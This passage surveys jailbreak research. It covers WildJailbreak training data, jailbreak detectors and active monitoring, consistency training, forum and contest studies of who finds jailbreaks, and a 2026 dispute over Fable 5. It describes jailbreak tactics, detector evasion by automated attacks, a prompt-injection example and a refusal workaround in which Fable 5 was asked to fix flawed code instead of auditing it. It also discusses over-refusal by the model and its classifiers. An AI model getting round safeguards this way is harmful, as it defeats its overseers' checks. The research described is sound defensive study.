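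According to the researchers, some of the tactics, such as opening with a disclaimer or presenting the request as a joke, had not been systematically documented before. They also describe users' conversations as a richer source than existing collections of jailbreaks. The conversations did yield more groups in total, but a set of 666 forum prompts from the census by Shen and colleagues yielded 510, or about 0.77 per prompt, compared with 0.34 for the conversations. Any collection yields fewer new tactics per prompt as it grows, so the comparison doesn't show that forum writers were more inventive, but it gives no reason to think they were less so.

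The researchers then had language models combine these tactics into new jailbreaks. They used the results mainly to build WildJailbreak, the collection on which Mao and colleagues later tested reasoning models. Its training part has about 262,000 requests, each with a suitable reply, in four groups:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests, paired with refusals
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to download copyright-free books legally, paired with answers
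- 82,728 harmful requests wrapped in two to seven of the mined tactics, paired with refusals
- 78,706 harmless requests wrapped in the same way, paired with answers

The harmless lookalikes are meant to stop the model from learning to refuse all role play. If every role-play prompt in the training data is paired with a refusal, the model can do well in training by refusing them all, and Claude v1.3 seems to have learned something like this. When half of the wrapped prompts should be answered, the wrapper no longer predicts the right reply, so the model has to decide based on the request inside.

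To see which groups mattered, the researchers trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on the same general instructions but different parts of the collection.

| Safety data used | Plain harmful requests answered | Wrapped harmful requests answered | Forum jailbreaks answered | Wrapped harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
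| Wrapped requests only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and wrapped | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The second row shows a direct test of mismatched generalization on a model whose safety data is public. The model had learned to refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, but it answered more than half of the wrapped ones. Training on wrapped requests largely closed that gap, as the hypothesis predicts.

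When trained on harmful requests alone, the model refused 54.4% of the wrapped harmless requests, compared with 1.6% when trained on all four groups. The narrower training also left it more vulnerable to forum jailbreaks. A model that refuses prompts because they look unfamiliar may recognise only the styles it has seen, while a model that attends to the request can handle new ones.

The 1.7% figure comes from test prompts generated by the same process. On prompts people had written for forums, the best model still answered 14%, about eight times the rate. The collection's tactics come from real users, but it is mostly machine-written and evidently doesn't cover everything hobbyists do.

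### Detectors that go out of date

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so a company may prefer to put a small jailbreak detector in front of it. To test how long such a detector stays useful, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of prompts from Jailbreak Chat. The archived pages record votes but not how often people used each prompt, so the researchers drew ten a day according to a simple model. Half of the imaginary users were novices, who chose a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes:

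P(prompt *i*) = *vᵢ* / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *vₘ*)

The other half were experienced users, who followed trends. For them, the researchers replaced each vote count with how fast it was rising. The remaining 900 jailbreaks came from the prompts they had relabelled from the census.

A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on the newest prompts, using its own classifications as labels. With a limit of one false alarm per thousand ordinary requests, the original detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one caught 99.7%. Weekly retraining with correct human labels did no better than self-training.

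Self-training works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. When the researchers started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the detector was no longer accurate enough for this and couldn't meet the same limit on false alarms. The simulation also made detection easier, because its 3,000 jailbreaks repeat just 76 distinct prompts, while real users modify the prompts they copy. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

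Automated attacks were a harder test. The self-trained detector caught 10% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of successful optimised suffixes, none of which resembled its training data. A second system, called active monitoring, caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the suffixes. When a reply looks harmful, the system separates the wrapper from the request and tries ten other forbidden requests in the same wrapper on a small model. If the small model gives at least five different kinds of harmful answer, it flags the wrapper as a jailbreak.

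Active monitoring checks what a wrapper does, so it doesn't need earlier examples with similar wording. But it raised a false alarm for about one ordinary request in a hundred, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, which stop working when the request changes.

### Teaching a model to ignore the wrapper

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that uses a model's own refusal of a plain request as the target response to the same request wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. The developer doesn't have to write refusals or explain why the wrapper works. Other researchers had devised the method to stop models from adopting a user's mistaken opinions.

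The team started from a standard set of harmful requests and wrapped them in role play, added text, or long lists of harmless tasks. They kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs for each model. They also tried a version that works on the model's internal activity instead of its replies. It minimises the average of

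‖ *h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(plain) ‖²

where *h* is the activity of the model in training and *h*₀ that of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that the two prompts share.

The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered |
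|---|---|---|
| Matching replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching internal activity | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On ClearHarm, one of the two jailbreak sets, matching replies cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. Matching internal activity lowered it much less but caused almost no extra refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar trade-off between safety and needless refusals when they edited small models' internal states.

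In principle, consistency should work in both directions, so that a harmless request in a strange wrapper gets the answer it would get without one. But in these experiments, the researchers' selection method left only training pairs that ended in a refusal, so the model could learn to treat wrappers as a sign of danger. Irpan and colleagues say they did not try to prevent this and expect that mixing in suitable harmless examples would help. The WildJailbreak results support this expectation, although no published test found so far combines the two methods. The harmless test sets had only 86 and 105 requests, so the figure of 75.5% could be off by about nine points either way.

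The researchers expected a further advantage from training a model on its own fresh replies. A fixed collection of refusals goes out of date when a company changes its policy, and training on an older model's replies may make a newer model worse. The jailbreak results gave little support to the second concern, since Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks after training on its predecessor's replies than after training on its own.

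The method still needs somebody to supply the wrappers. The researchers tested some wrappers that resembled the training ones and some that didn't, but reported only the combined results, so these can't show how well the training would protect a model from a kind of prompt that no hobbyist or program had yet produced.

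## Who finds new jailbreaks now

Before researchers can train a model to resist jailbreaks, as the Gemini 2.5 Flash team did, someone has to find the jailbreaks. In 2023 that was often a hobbyist. Studies published since 2025 differ on who finds them now, partly because they define a jailbreak differently and partly because few of them directly measure whether a jailbreak is new.

### Forum prompts against nine models

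The 2025 paper *PrompTrend* makes the fullest recent claim for hobbyists as a source of new jailbreaks. It describes a system that monitors online communities, and it states that users often share new techniques weeks or months before formal security assessments detect them.

From January to May 2025 the system gathered material from Discord, Reddit, security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 198 prompts. They rewrote each one in 71 ways, for instance by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent these versions to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows how often the models produced clearly harmful content.

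| Where the prompt came from | Prompts | Success, all models | Success, Claude models | Success, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The overall success rate was 2.0%, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates look very low compared with those of 2023, but they average over all 71 rewritings, some of which probably spoiled a prompt that had worked. The design allows for 14,058 attempts on each model, so 4.1% would be about 580 successes and 0.6% about 80, and a forum user needs only one. The average is therefore a poor measure of how good the best forum prompts were. The researchers also classed 44.9% of replies as partial or ambiguous, and a looser judge would have counted some of those as successes.

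The paper scores each prompt for risk and reports success rates of 11.3% for low-risk prompts and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones. No prompt scored higher than moderate. The overall success rate is lower than both, so these rates must come from a selected set of tests or a different way of counting.

The claim that hobbyists are weeks or months ahead rests on a citation to earlier work, and the paper's main example is DAN, from the winter of 2022. A diagram of a jailbreak spreading from forums to GitHub, Discord and Reddit shows a hypothetical case. The researchers took a single snapshot and left tracking over time to future work. To measure a lead, they would have needed to know when each technique first appeared in a community and when it first appeared in a paper or company report. They would also have needed to look for techniques that spread from papers or company reports to hobbyists.

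The "community" is loosely defined too. The system searched GitHub for security research repositories, where academics publish their code, and followed security researchers on Twitter, so some of the 198 prompts may have come from universities. *PrompTrend* is good evidence that people were still sharing jailbreaks in 2025 and that some of these worked on new models, but it doesn't show that hobbyists found them first.

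### A contest between people and a program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) compared human attackers with an automated one. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly wanted to show that developers test defences too gently. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting the attack to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

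As part of this work they ran an online contest on prompt injection with more than 500 entrants. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. For example, an agent sorting a user's messages might read one that instructs it to invite a stranger into a private channel. The user is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. The contest did not test whether a model refuses dangerous questions, so it is only indirect evidence about who finds jailbreaks.

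The shortest successful text on each challenge won $200, and the best overall scores won prizes from $250 to $8,000. Entrants saw a false name for each model and did not know whether a defence was in place. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence, Nasr and colleagues could compare the entrants with a search program allowed 800 tries.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios in which the attack succeeded |
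|---|---|
| All entrants, counted as one | 100% |
| The best entrant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| The search program, one run on each | 69% |
| Two other entrants who tried all 29 | Less than the program |

The first row says more about numbers than about talent. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. Most individual submissions failed in every challenge for which the paper gives a rate. The same reasoning applies to a large forum. Alex Albert argued in 2023 that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find more methods than ten researchers, which could be true even if none of the thousand were especially good.

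The program ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect it would do much better with several runs. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of two runs would succeed 90% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the program is more likely to fail on scenarios where it has already failed.

The best individual entrant beat the program by only about two scenarios out of 29, and people chose how much effort to put into each scenario. The result suggests that, in 2025, a company that relied on automated testing alone would have missed weaknesses that a crowd found. The paper doesn't show whether hobbyists or researchers lead, because it describes the entrants only as ranging from highly skilled to largely inexperienced. The program used a language model to propose and revise its attempts, so stronger models may since have closed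 the gap with people.

### Two million conversations and a toxicity score

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) suggests that new jailbreaks now come from academics. It examined 2,224,629 conversations between people and chatbots. Nearly two million came from two large public collections of ordinary use. The others included jailbreak attempts by visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and exchanges people posted on ShareGPT.

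If users were inventing ever more sophisticated attacks, one would expect jailbreaks to be more complex than ordinary talk and to become more so over time. The researchers calculated a dozen measures for a sample of about 104,000 conversations, including the length of messages, the variety of words, how far a program could compress the text and how predictable a small language model found it. They compared groups of messages with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

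*δ* = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

Here *X* is the score of a message picked at random from one group and *Y* the score of one from the other. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means the groups don't overlap. The researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range. The largest difference, 0.20, was in length. If there were no ties, a random message from one group would be longer than a random message from the other about 60% of the time.

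Jailbreak complexity also hardly changed over time in WildChat, the only collection with dated records covering a long enough period to measure this. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. They infer that academic research may be the only source of truly novel and highly complex jailbreaks, and that researchers should therefore be more careful about what they publish.

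The study's main weakness is how it identifies jailbreaks. It defines one as any conversation that ends in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. In practice, an automatic classifier scored the messages for toxicity. If both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak. If only the user's did, it counted as a failed one. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

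Toxicity classifiers respond mainly to insults, threats, obscenity and hate. A courteous role-play prompt that asks for help with a crime can score low, and a request in Base64 looks like meaningless characters, so the study would count both as normal conversation. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets a crude joke back counts as a successful jailbreaker, even if the model would have told the joke to anyone.

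Labelling mistakes like these shrink the measured difference between the groups. As an invented example, suppose real jailbreaks score ten points higher than ordinary messages on some measure, but only a fifth of the conversations labelled as jailbreaks are real ones. The measured difference would then be about two points. The small differences in the study would be expected if jailbreaks were simple, but also if the labels were poor.

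Creo and colleagues judged by outcome because nobody can reliably read intent from a chat log. This is sensible for measuring how much unpleasant text chatbots produce. But a jailbreak, as Wei and colleagues used the term in 2023, requires a request that the model was trained to refuse, and a toxicity score doesn't show whether a request meets that condition.

Even with perfect labels, complexity would be a poor sign of novelty. Rewording a request in the past tense is a very simple trick, yet it worked on GPT-4o. Later versions of DAN were longer and more elaborate but used no new idea. The study also didn't include jailbreaks from academic papers for comparison, so it can't show that those are more complex than the public's.

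*WildTeaming at Scale* provides evidence that ordinary users with no thought of publishing also find new jailbreaks. Its researchers found tactics in users' chats that, in their judgement, nobody had systematically documented.

### Papers that repeat known weaknesses

Some jailbreak researchers doubt that their field is producing much that is new. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog section of a large machine learning conference, Javier Rando argues that jailbreak research has become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet was a contest in which teams tried to label photographs more accurately than the previous winner. Rando writes that academics similarly compete for slightly higher attack success rates and learn little about why models fail.

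He distinguishes papers that reveal an unknown weakness from papers that exploit a known one slightly more effectively, and he sees little academic value in the second kind. Everyone knows that role play and encodings can work, so another fictional scenario or code adds nothing. He also sees little point in showing that a small change to an attack gets past a patch, because patches don't remove the underlying weakness. He notes that people who test defences still use the original optimised suffixes of 2023 instead of their marginally better successors, which he takes as a sign of how little the refinements matter.

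Rando thinks researchers should not work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Good reasons include breaking a defence that its makers claim is robust and studying new kinds of system, such as models that take several kinds of input or agents that act for a user.

The post records three replies from colleagues, with his answers.

- **Authors are bad judges of their own work.** People tend to believe that their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help to decide. Rando agrees, but still thinks that such criticism encourages reflection, and suggests asking outsiders' opinions before a project starts.
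- **Small steps have value.** Work on jailbreaks brings people into the field and builds up shared knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, and says only that people should choose more promising problems where they can.
- **Systems are getting safer.** He accepts this as a description of products in use. He attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components, which protect users but also make it harder for outsiders to study the problem. A determined attacker has still broken every system in some way.

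Rando did not count papers, but much of the record fits his judgement of the literature. AutoDAN started from DAN and borrowed its scoring from forum practice. The large 2025 study of poems tested, much more thoroughly, something users had tried on the day ChatGPT was released. Many-shot jailbreaking counts against a sweeping version of the criticism, because it used a weakness that came with longer prompts and researchers are credited with discovering it. The past-tense study shows how hard it would be to sort the papers, since it could be called either another rewording or the discovery of a gap in refusal training that several companies had missed.

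One of Rando's examples of a novel vulnerability is "latent-space interventions", in which an attacker directly changes a model's internal activity. Only people with access to the model's weights can do this, and they don't need a prompt. Researchers may therefore lead in finding weaknesses that hobbyists can't test, while adding fewer new ideas for attacks that anyone can type into a chat window.

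### Prizes, bounties and datasets

Payments for jailbreaks have made hobbyists and researchers harder to tell apart, though these studies treat them as separate groups. The entrants in the 2025 contest worked for prizes, and their attacks appeared in a paper from three of the largest AI companies. OpenAI paid remote workers to attack GPT-5-Mini. Anthropic's 2026 study of answer quality took more of its ciphers from outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme than from academic papers. The writer of the ENI LIME prompts calls himself an independent red-team researcher.

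Bounties change what the public can see as well as who takes part. Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it for votes or report it privately for money, and companies usually want the details kept quiet until they have a fix. If the better jailbreaks go to companies, public forums will understate what their users can do. *PrompTrend* found that none of its 198 prompts scored as high-risk and suggests that the most serious techniques may be kept private, but its data can't test this. The same uncertainty affects every comparison that relies on public posts, and it has probably grown since 2023.

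For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse datasets of test prompts for red teaming. Some wanted to observe jailbreaks "in the wild", while others wanted to fill a technical gap or meet a regulation. They wrote prompts from scratch, adapted existing collections or took material from people's conversations with models. The practitioners' training affected whether they saw the job as open-ended exploration or as classification.

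The sample is small, and the researchers did not aim to measure how many prompts begin on forums. But the interviews help explain why prompts are hard to credit. A prompt can pass from a Discord channel into a dataset, and from there into a second dataset and a company's tests, and by then nobody may know who wrote it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also argue that such collections determine which harms a company looks for. Practitioners' ideas of risk tended to leave out the context of use, the kind of interaction and who the user is. Users could know about a weakness for some time before any test recorded it, if it appears only over a long conversation or in a language that the collection omits.

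### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a disagreement over one reported jailbreak led the US government to force two AI models off the market. On 9 June Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the general public. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

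On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

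Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and she gave the fullest public account of the technique. Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) reports that the researchers gave Fable 5 software with known flaws, and it refused to examine the software for security problems. When they asked it to fix the software instead, it wrote corrections, which revealed where the flaws were. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the corrections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model itself produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

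Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak. She wrote that programmers need to ask for repairs and for tests that confirm them, and "that is not a guardrail bypass". About 100 security professionals asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls, arguing that other companies' models could review code in much the same way.

The technique does, however, qualify as a jailbreak under the definition that Wei and colleagues used in 2023. The model refused one prompt, the researchers replaced it with another, and the reply contained what the refused prompt had asked for. The definition does not depend on whether the information is dangerous or whether the person could get it elsewhere. It worked well enough when researchers tested requests that nearly everyone thought a chatbot should refuse. But Fable 5 also refused many requests that Anthropic itself considered harmless, and getting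 past those refusals may do no damage.

Anthropic had done this deliberately. Besides training the model to refuse, it ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies, and set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. The company calls this extra blocking a safety margin. In its terms, a minor jailbreak gets through something that falls inside the margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak produces a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

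Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it had chosen the reviewer who agreed with it. But anyone with the report and an account could check its claims about other models by repeating the test. The government's side is known mainly from unnamed sources. One told Axios that Anthropic had treated the release with a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by moving to repair the problem or pause access. An official said that the administration did not regard other models as threats to national security because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, the threat depended on how powerful the model was, so even a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model was alarming. Anthropic and Moussouris looked at what the technique had actually drawn out of the model, and by that measure such a gap was minor.

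After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a common way to score a jailbreak's severity, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The table gives the four criteria and a rough estimate, based on the published facts, of how the Amazon technique would score.

| Criterion | What a high score means | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than existing tools allow | Low, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right |
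| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack | Unclear: the request was simple, but people did further work by hand |
| Discoverability | Anyone can easily learn the technique | High, at least once newspapers had described it |

The June 2026 proposal gave no rule for combining the four scores, which matters for a case as mixed as this one. The first criterion is the most useful addition to the older measures, because an attack can have a 100% success rate while eliciting only information that other models all provide freely.

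The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but published no rate for other ways of asking. It also said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted repair would only weaken the model for defenders.

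The researchers who found this jailbreak worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, and were neither hobbyists nor academics. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but the public record doesn't show whether any of them had noticed this narrower weakness, or how many customers had. For three days, anyone who gave Fable 5 a faulty program and asked for a repair could have received much the same output, and most would have had no reason to think of it as a jailbreak. The Amazon researchers contributed by trying both requests and comparing the replies.

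When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic opened a programme where outside researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for the company to review. It runs on HackerOne, a website that handles reports of security flaws.
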